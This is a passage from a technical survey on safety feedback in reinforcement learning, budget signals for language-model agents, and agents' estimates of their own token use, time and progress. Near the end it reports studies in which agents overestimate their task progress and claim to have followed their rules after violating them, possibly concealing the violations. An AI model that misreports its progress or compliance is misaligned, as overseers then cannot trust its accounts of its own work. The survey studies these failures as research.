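These noisy labels carry information about distance that perfect ones lack. A perfect label is "safe" everywhere inside the limit, but the share of noisy labels that are "safe" depends on how far away the limit is. The agent needs many labels to estimate that share. If it asked about only one action, it would need about 400 labels to estimate $f$ with a standard error of 0.1 near $f=0$, and about 5,700 near $f=4$, where almost all the labels are the same. Because all actions share the weights $w$, LoBiSaRL can combine labels from different states and needs fewer for each.

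LoBiSaRL assumes a known bound on how fast the features change, which plays the role of $K$. It also assumes a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, that changes the state only a little at each step. From these it calculates the most that $f$ could fall before the run ends. The agent may take an action only if a cautious estimate of $f$ minus this possible fall stays above a threshold. This is a safety margin like those for late readings. The threshold has to be strict because even if each action has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all 50 are safe is only about 95 percent.

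The experiments used 100 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with runs of 50 steps. The agent moved in the intended direction 80 percent of the time.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Generalized linear model, current step only | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but lowered the reward by 0.10. Wachi and colleagues generated the safety functions from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so the results do not show how well the algorithm performs when its model is wrong.

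In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also assume that the share of "safe" answers depends on a hidden number. Their algorithm improves a policy in small steps, and with high probability every policy it tries meets an average constraint. The algorithm divides by the distance to the limit, so it needs the most accurate estimates near the limit. An error of 0.01 changes the quotient by about 10 percent when the distance is 0.10, but can double it when the distance is 0.02.

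To come within about $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ runs, the same as an earlier method that receives numerical feedback. But each run needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ judgements, so the total is about $\epsilon^{-8}$ judgements. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 64 times as many runs and 256 times as many judgements. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might need fewer runs or judgements.

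In Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment, a full training run has 300 steps, with 1,024 responses per step and 256 safety judgements per response. That is about 79 million judgements for the constraint alone, so they simulated the evaluators. They estimate that no policy the algorithm tried broke the limit. A method without this guarantee, using the same feedback, broke it at 43.5 percent of steps but reached a higher helpfulness score (2.94 against 2.74).

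### One label for a whole run

Labelling single steps is tedious, so Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, collect labels for longer segments. The evaluator watches a run and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The algorithm, RLSF, must then infer which steps were unsafe.

A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of theirs. In long segments this product is close to zero. For 500 steps that are each safe with a probability of 99 percent, it is 0.7 percent, which makes training unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment. Its estimate for a step that occurs $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones is

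$$p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

and it assigns a cost of 1 if this is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Unsafe steps never occur in safe segments, so with enough data RLSF always assigns them a cost of 1. It can also assign that cost to safe steps. If six of ten runs through a harmless doorway end in a collision with a table, the doorway gets six "unsafe" labels and four "safe" ones, and RLSF treats it as unsafe. These errors can only make the agent too cautious. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit on the inferred cost also stays within the limit on the true cost. However, if the agent starts to avoid the doorway, it may never collect the labels that would correct the mistake.

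RLSF requests labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison it used about 1,950 queries on average and did better than other ways of choosing runs, which had a budget of 2,000. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks it reached about 80 percent of the reward of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true costs. In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, one of seven that used a single label for each whole run, the reward was only 9.4 compared with 14.3, and Chirra and colleagues found that the inferred cost was especially exaggerated there. Allowing some extra cost improved the reward, but allowing too much would void the guarantee.

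The other four benchmark tasks and the separate driving tests needed a label for every step. The benchmark tasks needed this because the agent touched small obstacles only briefly. In the driving tests, the untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled "unsafe", and the algorithm could have learned nothing from the labels.

A person who stops a run as soon as it becomes unsafe gives more information than one who labels the run afterwards, because all the earlier steps must have been safe. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses simulated stops of this kind. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses people's stops to build a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of future errors. A slow reaction would make a stop less informative, because the last few steps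 before it could also be unsafe.

### Signed distances and indicator costs

RLSF infers an *indicator cost*, which is 1 for unsafe steps and 0 for safe ones. A *signed distance* also gives the distance to the boundary of the safe set, and is positive inside the set and negative outside. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) trains a simulated racing car with a related signal, the smallest of the car's distance to the edge of the track and the amounts by which its speed and turning rate are below their limits. The car is within all its limits when this number is at least zero. The size of the number depends on the units. A car 0.5 metres from the edge and 2 metres per second below its speed limit gets a value of 0.5, from the edge, but if the designer measured distance in centimetres, the value would be 2, from the speed.

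Some costs are graded only outside the safe set. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) uses a binary cost for speeding, but for some hazards it uses a cost that grows as the agent goes deeper into them. The graded cost separates slight violations from severe ones but, like the binary cost, gives the agent no warning inside the safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) addresses this by starting the cost earlier, when the car enters a state from which it can no longer avoid a future violation.

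A neural network can learn a signed distance directly from examples whose true distances have been measured. *Constraining Streaming Flow Models for Adapting Learned Robot Trajectory Distributions* (2026) does this and also pushes the slope of the learned function towards 1, because moving one metre straight away from a boundary should add one metre to the distance.

Often the only data for learning a limit are safe-or-unsafe labels. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A person can mark a camera image as a spill far more easily than they can say how close the robot is to spilling. But a classifier trained on such labels gives nearly the same score to all safe images, and the score drops abruptly at the boundary. A safety filter based on this classifier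 can't tell careful actions from risky ones until the robot is about to spill.

Nakamura and colleagues use the same labels but train the score to change at a steady rate between safe and failed examples. On the real robot, they ran 60 trials with each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a backup policy, smooth score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
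| Adjusts the action, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the action, smooth score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The ordinary classifier was precise enough to prevent spills, but the arm often failed to lift the bag. The smooth score more than doubled the success rate without extra labels.

The improvement was smaller in a simulated driving task. Nakamura and colleagues report that adjusting the action instead of switching to a backup reduced the average correction by 45 percent with the smooth score and by 13 percent with the ordinary classifier. But the switching filter made larger corrections with the smooth score than with the ordinary classifier. Between the two adjusting filters, the average correction was 1.1 with the smooth score and 1.3 with the ordinary classifier.

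The designer chooses how fast the smooth score changes, and the labels do not measure the distance to the limit, so the score is not a true distance. The filter can use it to rank actions, but not to certify that every point within $h/K$ of a given point is safe. The method has no formal safety guarantee.

### When a yes or no is the better question

The main argument for binary labels is that people find them easier to give. Chirra and colleagues add that people are less consistent when they give numbers, citing a 2017 study of human feedback by Christiano and colleagues. But they did not test this themselves, since a script produced all their labels from the true costs. Their experiments show what an algorithm can learn from consistent labels, but not whether people would label borderline cases consistently.

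Ease of labelling also matters less when a machine gives the feedback. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained language models with an automatic judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Some runs used this probability as the reward, and others rounded it to 0 or 1. Rounding saved no labelling effort, because the judge had already produced the probability. The training method compares eight responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. For harmful requests, this happened in 92 percent of groups with the rounded reward and in 70 to 75 percent with the probability. The rounded reward also led to more harm that the judge missed.

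Graded feedback does not always make a large difference. *StepSafe* (2026) trained a monitor to decide when to interrupt another agent. The monitor scored 41.0 overall with a binary reward and 41.2 with a graded one. The graded reward raised the share of unsafe runs it stopped from 63 to 72 percent, and the share in which its first stop came exactly at the boundary from 27 to 31 percent.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because they change several things at once. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) replaced a constraint on the lowest safety value in a run with a limit on the sum of violation costs, and the agent then succeeded in only 4.6 percent of trials on tasks with safety constraints. The replacement changed both the feedback and how the agent combined it over time.

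When an instrument can measure the distance to a limit, there is little reason to reduce the measurement to a label. When only people can recognize a violation, such as a spill or a rude answer, binary labels may be the only practical choice, and the agent has to make up for the missing detail with more labels, stronger assumptions or more caution. A scale with three or five levels might be nearly as easy for people to use and give the agent more information near the boundary. Lee and colleagues did not test such a scale, although they could easily have built one from their judge's probabilities.

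## How fine a budget signal language-model agents need

Language models often work under a budget, such as a number of tokens or of *tool calls* (actions like a web search or a computer command). Stating the budget once at the start often has little effect, although it should in principle be enough, since a model can read its own past text. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) finds that even an explicit token budget does not reliably limit how long a model reasons. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that when a budget is far too small, models may exceed it and write more than they would under a realistic one. Researchers and developers have therefore tried showing models their remaining budget as they work, using signals ranging from a few markers to an exact count.

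### Eight markers or two hundred

In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how precise a budget signal should be. They trained models that reason at length before answering a mathematics problem, and inserted special markers into the text as the model wrote it. By default, a marker appears after each eighth of the budget, and the last one means an eighth is left. They compared this with markers every 50 tokens, markers every 250 tokens, and no markers.

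| Signal | Markers at a budget of 10,000 | Distance between them | Markers at a budget of 2,000 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Every 50 tokens | 200 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Every 250 tokens | 40 | 250 | 8 | 250 |
| Every eighth of the budget | 8 | 1,250 | 8 | 250 |

The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Markers at eighths gave the best results, and the 250-token interval did better than the 50-token one. Wen and colleagues show the accuracies only in a plot, so the differences are hard to state exactly.

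Wen and colleagues did not try four or sixteen markers, so eight may not be the best number. Replacing a marker every 50 tokens with markers at eighths also changes three things at once: the number of levels, how often markers interrupt the text, and whether a marker stands for a count of tokens or a share of the budget. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the eighths and the 250-token interval put their markers in the same places, so any difference there would come from what the markers mean. At smaller budgets, the eighths are closer together than the 250-token markers. Wen and colleagues discuss only the overall ranking, suggesting that models learn more easily from shares and that sparse markers disturb the reasoning less.

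How well a model uses its markers also depends heavily on training. After learning from worked examples, the model practised by reinforcement learning. Its reward depended mostly on a correct answer and partly on the answer's length $n$ relative to the budget $B$, through the term

$$\max\Big(1-\gamma\Big(\frac{B-n}{B}\Big)^2,\;0\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for longer ones. An answer that is 10 percent too short scores 0.99 on this term, one that is 10 percent too long scores 0.84, and one that is 25 percent too long scores nothing.

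After training at a budget of 6,000 tokens, the model kept 47.0 percent of its answers within a budget of 2,000. Further training at 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens raised that to 86.8 percent, with the same eight markers. Accuracy at 2,000 tokens rose much less, from 79.6 to 83.6 percent, probably in part because the test let a model that ran out of tokens give a final answer based on its unfinished reasoning.

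### Why fewer markers can work better

At a budget of 10,000 tokens, every 25th marker of the 50-token scheme completes another eighth of the budget, so the finer signal includes everything the coarser one provides. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal agent could not do worse with the finer signal. If the prompt states the budget, all four versions give the model access to the same information, because it could count its own tokens. They differ only in how easily the model can learn to use that information.

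A model needs practice with every marker. Wen and colleagues set the budget for each of their 41,000 worked examples to the length of its answer, rounded up to a multiple of 50, so any answer longer than about 400 tokens contains all eight markers. When markers instead appear every 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer contains only about 20 of the 200 markers needed for a budget of 10,000 tokens. Many training answers are even shorter, so markers for large counts rarely appear in training.

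The model should be able to apply what it learns at one budget to others. After 1,750 tokens, it should finish if its budget is 2,000 but carry on if its budget is 10,000. If the markers count tokens, the model has to learn to combine each one with the budget in the prompt. If they mark eighths of the budget instead, the last one means it is time to finish, whatever the budget.

However, a share of the budget doesn't show how many tokens are left. The last marker leaves 250 tokens under a budget of 2,000 and 1,250 under a budget of 10,000. If checking the answer takes 500 tokens, the model should do so only in the second case. The marker is the same in both cases, so here too the model has to refer back to the prompt.

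If the finer signals did worse mainly because the agents had too little practice with them, more training should reduce the difference, as it did in the four-room grid world. Wen and colleagues did not compare their signals at different amounts of training, so their ranking may not hold for larger or better-trained models.

### Exact counts for agents that call tools

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested models without training them for the purpose. Their Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool response with the exact number of calls used and remaining, and the comparison agents get no such note. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in three settings, each with a different version of Google's Gemini.

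| Task | Calls allowed | Without the tracker | With the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 70 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench, retail) | 10 | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench, retail) | 30 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench, retail) | 50 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 10 per tool | 10.3 | 12.8 |
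| Web research (BrowseComp) | 100 per tool | 12.6 | 14.6 |

The largest gain came in software repair with a tight budget. Without the tracker, agents used an average of 46.0 of their 50 calls, so many probably ran out before finishing the repair. With the tracker, they used about as many calls, 45.7, but solved about 50 percent more tasks. An agent that knows it has five calls left can stop investigating and complete its repair. With 60 calls but no tracker, agents solved 53.2 percent of tasks, so seeing the count helped slightly more than ten extra calls did.

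In web research the agents had the opposite problem. With 100 searches allowed, the agent without the tracker made only about 14 on average, often stopping because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck. The tracker improved results for all three models on all three research benchmarks, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The savings were clearer, since an agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 did as well as an agent without it and a budget of 100, and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9.

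The customer-service results are harder to explain by the count alone. Agents without the tracker averaged fewer than seven calls and did equally well with 30 or 50 allowed, so the limit no longer affected them. Yet at 50 calls, the tracker still raised the share of tasks solved from 59.0 to 63.2 percent, and the share solved in all four attempts from 26.3 to 36.0 percent. It cannot have done this by preventing agents from running out of calls. Agents may have worked more thoroughly because they knew they had plenty left, or other parts of the prompt may have helped.

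The tracker does come with other text. The instructions for web research divide the remaining budget into four bands and recommend a different way of working in each:

| Budget left | Searches | Pages to open |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30 to 70 percent | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10 to 30 percent | 1 focused query | At most 1 |
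| Under 10 percent | A single query or page, and only if essential | See left |

The agent sees an exact count, but to follow the advice exactly it would only need to know which of the four bands it was in. Liu and colleagues did not test the counts and the bands separately. Their experiments show that the two together help, but an agent that saw only the name of its current band might have done just as well.

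Like the markers at eighths, the bands are based on shares of the budget, which do not always suit the decision. An agent with all ten of its searches left may make up to five at once, while one with ten left out of a hundred should make only one. Some difference makes sense, because the second agent has already done most of its research. But an agent with a total budget of five searches could follow the advice and use them all in its first batch.

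BATS, a larger system from the same paper, also uses the remaining budget to plan its research and to decide whether to pursue a lead, drop it or start again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 14.6 percent for the tracker alone. Little of this gain can come from a better signal, since both systems receive the same counts. Planning and verification raised the score from 14.6 to 18.7 percent when BATS stopped at its first verified answer, and spending leftover calls on further attempts raised it to 24.6 percent. The full system made about 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent.

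### A countdown compared with an unrelated sentence

Any text added to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so a fair test of a budget signal needs a placebo. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran such a test with an open 30-billion-parameter model repairing short programs. At each turn, the model submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests the program passed. The main budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The placebo was a sentence about as long as the budget signal that described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

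| Budget enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% |

Adding a sentence that stated the enforced budget seemed to help by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence. But adding an unrelated sentence helped by 7.2 points, so the apparent benefit did not come from knowing the budget. The unrelated sentence's 2.8-point advantage had a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.7 to 6.2 points. With an even tighter budget, its advantage was 4.2 points.

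Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown that gave the exact number of tokens left at every turn. Agents given the countdown repaired 58.0 percent of the programs, compared with 58.7 percent for agents that got an unrelated line instead. With 138 runs of each kind, the comparison is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

These results cast some doubt on the gains from Budget Tracker, which was tested without a placebo even though it adds much more text. The customer-service gains at 50 calls are especially questionable, because the budget did not limit those agents. But the two experiments also differ in how much an agent can do with the information. In the repair test, the evaluator checks each program as soon as it arrives, so the agent does not have to save tokens for a final step. The agent also makes only one or two attempts, so it has little to plan. An agent with 50 calls has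 to divide them between investigating, editing and testing, and can run out before it finishes.

The budget's unit may also matter. An agent knows that one more search uses one call, but it cannot easily tell how many tokens its next attempt will take. Nabi and colleagues suggest that showing the budget might help more when it is counted in rounds, and propose repeating their experiment with such a budget. They also caution that larger models and longer tasks might give different results.

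### An exact reading on request

Some agents run out of budget even though they can check exactly how much is left at any time. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models large repetitive jobs, such as extracting product details from millions of shop listings. The budget was 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and reused input tokens at a tenth. This was too small for the agents to process every item with the model itself, so they had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. The instructions told them to check their remaining tokens and time regularly with the tools provided, and warned that the run would end when either ran out.

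Of the 60 runs, 21 ended because the agent ran out of tokens, and in eight of those it had not delivered the required output. Four of the eight were runs of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In one run, according to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to monitor the budget. It then started a script that labelled thousands of examples by repeatedly calling the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

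The reading was exact, but of little use while the script was running. As with the water tank, the agent needs a safety margin for the wait between readings. In the same paper, a smaller model used 5 million tokens to produce 12,765 labels for shop listings, or about 390 tokens each. At that rate, a script that labels 5,000 listings would use nearly 2 million tokens between two readings, so the margin would have to be about that large. The agent could avoid the problem by having the script check the budget itself, or by running it in small batches.

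To find out how much the limit had lowered scores, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without stopping them at 5 million tokens. The average score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on recognizing machine-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on the shop listings, from 0.18 to 0.39, but improved much less on a third task. Each run was repeated only once, so chance may explain part of these changes.

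For most agents, however, the budget was not the main obstacle. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs did clearly worse than the same model did when it answered the items one by one, and 47 still did after the reruns. One agent read its budget correctly but stopped with almost 4.95 million tokens left, because it had seen only the first 49 lines of its input file and thought they were the whole job.

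An agent planning its spending has to predict how much more it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that strong agents are not necessarily good at this. Agents also need an incentive to stay within the budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), many agents whose training had not penalized overspending still overspent, even with exact counts at every turn.

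### Countdowns in deployed models

Anthropic offers an exact token countdown for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer can set a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, and the model then receives a running count of the tokens it has left. The feature is still in beta, but most of Anthropic's recent models support it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

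The count covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results it gets back and its final text. In the documentation's example, a model starts with 100,000 tokens and uses 5,000 to reason and call a tool. The result takes up 2,800, and another round of reasoning and a second tool call use 4,000, which leaves 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a report of 6,000 leave 81,000. The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but each token counts against the budget only once.

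The budget is advisory, and a model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it, so Anthropic recommends also setting a separate hard limit on the output of each request. The countdown is meant to let the model finish in an orderly way, for example by summarizing its findings, before that limit cuts it off.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* said that if the budget is clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse to start, do a much smaller version of the task, or stop early with a partial result. The documentation advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before they look for other causes. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, by contrast, models disregarded a budget they could not meet. A model that follows its budget is easier to control, but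 a badly chosen budget also affects it more.

A wrong count has a similar effect. Developers can also supply the remaining budget themselves, which is useful when their program has shortened the conversation and the server can no longer count the removed text. If they subtract the tokens already used but still send the full conversation, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up too soon. In the example above, if the developer enters 88,200 before the third request and the server subtracts the same 11,800 tokens again, the countdown would end at about 69,200 instead of 81,000. The error acts as an unintended safety margin that grows with the length of the conversation. Showing the budget to the exact token does not help if the count is wrong by thousands.

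Keeping an exact number up to date can also cost money. Providers charge less for input that a model has recently processed, but only if the text has not changed. Anthropic warns that a developer who updates the remaining budget with every request loses this saving for any stored text that contains the number. It recommends setting the budget once and letting the server count down. A developer who has to supply the figure could round it down to one of a few levels, so that it changes only when the remaining budget drops to the next level. Anthropic's documentation reports no tests of a rounded budget.

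## Agents that must estimate their own status

An agent with an exact token countdown knows how many tokens it has left, but it still has to estimate whether they are enough to finish the task. The number it will need depends on what it does next and what it runs into, so no display can show that number in advance.

### Narrow estimates and correct ones

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens left and its task will take 12,000. If it estimates that the task will take 6,000 to 7,000, it continues as planned and runs out before delivering anything. If it estimates 5,000 to 15,000, it knows it may not finish, so it can save a partial result before continuing. The narrow estimate is more *precise*, but only the wide one is *accurate*, because it contains the true value.

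A properly working gauge gives a range that always contains the true value, so a narrower range gives the agent more information. But an agent that estimates its own status can narrow its estimate without learning anything, so Blackwell's argument that a finer signal can only help does not apply to such estimates.

Statisticians compare such ranges with an *interval score*, where lower is better. For a range meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, the score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Measured in thousands of tokens, the narrow estimate scores 1 + 20 × 5 = 101 and the wide one scores 10.

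Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, compared agents' own 90 percent ranges with those of a statistical model trained on recorded runs. These are the results for forecasts of a task's total token use, made before the start:

| Source of the range | Average width | Contained the true total | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 354,000 | 52.7% | 3.33 million |
| Statistical model | 752,000 | 82.0% | 1.55 million |

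The agents' main fault was overconfidence. Their ranges were less than half as wide as the statistical model's but scored more than twice as badly. Their best guesses were not much worse than the statistical model's. On software repairs with GPT-5.4, the agent's guess was off by 152,000 tokens on average and the statistical model's by 144,000.

The same agent may use very different numbers of tokens on the same task, so even an ideal forecaster could not give a range in advance that is both narrow and reliable. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. The largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' advance estimates of their token use were systematically too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual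 use (at most 0.39), although they gave a rough idea of which tasks would use more.

### Asking an agent about its own recorded runs

An agent can revise its estimate as it works. To test how well agents do this, Lin and colleagues record a run without enforcing a budget. They then show the same model the record up to a certain turn, including the tokens used so far, and ask whether the run can still succeed within a given budget. The model answers with a range for the amount still needed or with "impossible". They repeat this for every turn except the last. Because they ask outside the run, the tokens spent on estimating don't add to the task's token count.

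The test, BAGEN, covers four environments:

| Environment | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair software | A token budget based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Manage stock and reach a cash target | Separate budgets for time, storage and money |

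The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. If a run succeeds and its true remaining cost is $R$, a range from $L$ to $H$ scores

$$S=\mathbf 1[L\le R\le H]\cdot\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{H-L}{R}\Big),$$

and "impossible" scores zero. If the run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 1,100 to 1,200 scores zero because it misses. So does a range of 500 to 1,500, because it is as wide as the need itself.

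This formula penalizes wide ranges much more than the interval score does, and it can reward an agent for giving too narrow a range. Suppose the remaining need is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. A range of about 960 to 1,500 then has the best expected score, 0.30, but contains the true need only 54 percent of the time. A range of 550 to 1,450 contains it 90 percent of the time but has an expected score of 0.12. An agent that knew its own uncertainty perfectly would therefore score best with ranges that miss the true need almost half the time, so a low hit rate in BAGEN does not by itself show that an agent misjudges its needs.

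### Too optimistic for too long

On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8 percent), but its ranges contained the true need only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation. Much of this weak correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which was usually the worst at both. Without Qwen, the correlation between success and the share of ranges that contained the true need is close to zero in the published figures for the three environments with a success rate.

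In all 20 combinations of model and environment, estimates that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Some of the low estimates may be less mistaken than they look. The test compares the agent's estimate with the number of tokens it went on to use in the recorded run, when it did not have to save them. An agent working under a real limit might have found a way to finish using fewer tokens.

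### A yes or no is easier than a range

Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate what Sokoban runs would need. In half of the test cases, the run could still succeed within the budget. Before training, the model judged 25.5 percent of cases correctly, while random guessing would get about 50 percent. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90 percent. Lin and colleagues think the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the answer format.

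Ranges improved less. The untrained model's ranges contained the true need in 10.5 percent of the feasible cases, and the headline result after training, including reinforcement learning, is 47 percent. The full results show that this figure depends on how wide the ranges in the worked examples were:

| Ranges in the worked examples | Yes-or-no accuracy | Ranges containing the true need | Median error of the midpoint | Reward |
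|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the need | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% | 0.277 |
| Within 30% of the need | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% | 0.210 |
| Within 30%, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% | 0.264 |
| Within 500 tokens | 90.3% | 84.7% | 68% | 0.087 |
| Within 1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% | 0.087 |

The model could learn to give ranges that were usually correct, but only by making them very wide. The version whose ranges missed most often earned the highest reward in this table. The reward uses the same formula as the test, plus a small bonus for correct "impossible" answers. The yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed.

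The yes-or-no question is easier because a wide range is often enough to answer it. If the agent knows it needs between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, it can be sure that a budget of 40,000 is enough and that 3,000 is not, but it cannot tell whether 10,000 is enough. The 90 percent accuracy may therefore depend on how many test cases were close calls. The training also transferred poorly, with models trained on one task keeping only 17 to 36 percent of their reward on another.

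Even so, a yes or no can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each of the five original models at its first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings can be large even though alarms mostly come in the last fifth of a run, because a single "impossible" stops a run even if the agent would have changed its mind a turn later. If an agent had an independent 10 percent chance of saying "impossible" at each turn, it would stop 72 percent of runs within 12 turns. A single "impossible" can also stop runs that would have succeeded.

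The averages also combine environments with very different results. Warehouse produced 545 of the 562 false alarms and, for every model, the largest or second-largest savings. Its targets are partly artificial, since the researchers deliberately made half of them unreachable. Software repair produced no false alarms, and its savings ranged from 7 to 51 percent.

### Estimates of time, progress and compliance

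By contrast, agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to predict how long they would take on each of 222 tasks and compared the answers with separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83 percent of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63 percent. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. A safety margin that corrects an agent's low token estimates could therefore make its time estimates worse.

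An agent can more easily estimate how long a finished run took if it has a record of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a factor of 1.07 when the transcript included timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.38 after Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them.

Agents can also misjudge what they have already achieved. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models carry out household tasks in a simulation and report at each step which requirements they had met. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The simulation sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress. In one case, an agent dropped a piece of bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed. The models still tended to be more confident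 in correct reports than in wrong ones.

An agent's own report of whether it followed its rules can be very unreliable. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied after 12 of 20 violations, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so after 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did so in 10 and 5 runs, respectively. These counts do not show whether an agent failed to notice its violation or concealed it. An agent can also follow a rule without being able to state it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training raised a model's compliance from 4 to 90 percent, while its score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

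### When checking is worth its cost

An agent can check whether it is within a constraint instead of relying on its own judgement, as a driver does by watching the gap to the car in front. Wray and colleagues point out that constraints usually reduce an agent's options, but a constraint whose status is unclear adds actions that measure it. The agent then has to weigh the value of a measurement against its risk and the resources it uses. They call this a significant new challenge and offer no general method for it. Their early prototype simply favours measuring.

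For example, suppose an action scores 10 if it stays within the limit and loses 30 if it doesn't. The agent believes it will comply with probability $p$, and a perfect check subtracts 1 from the score.

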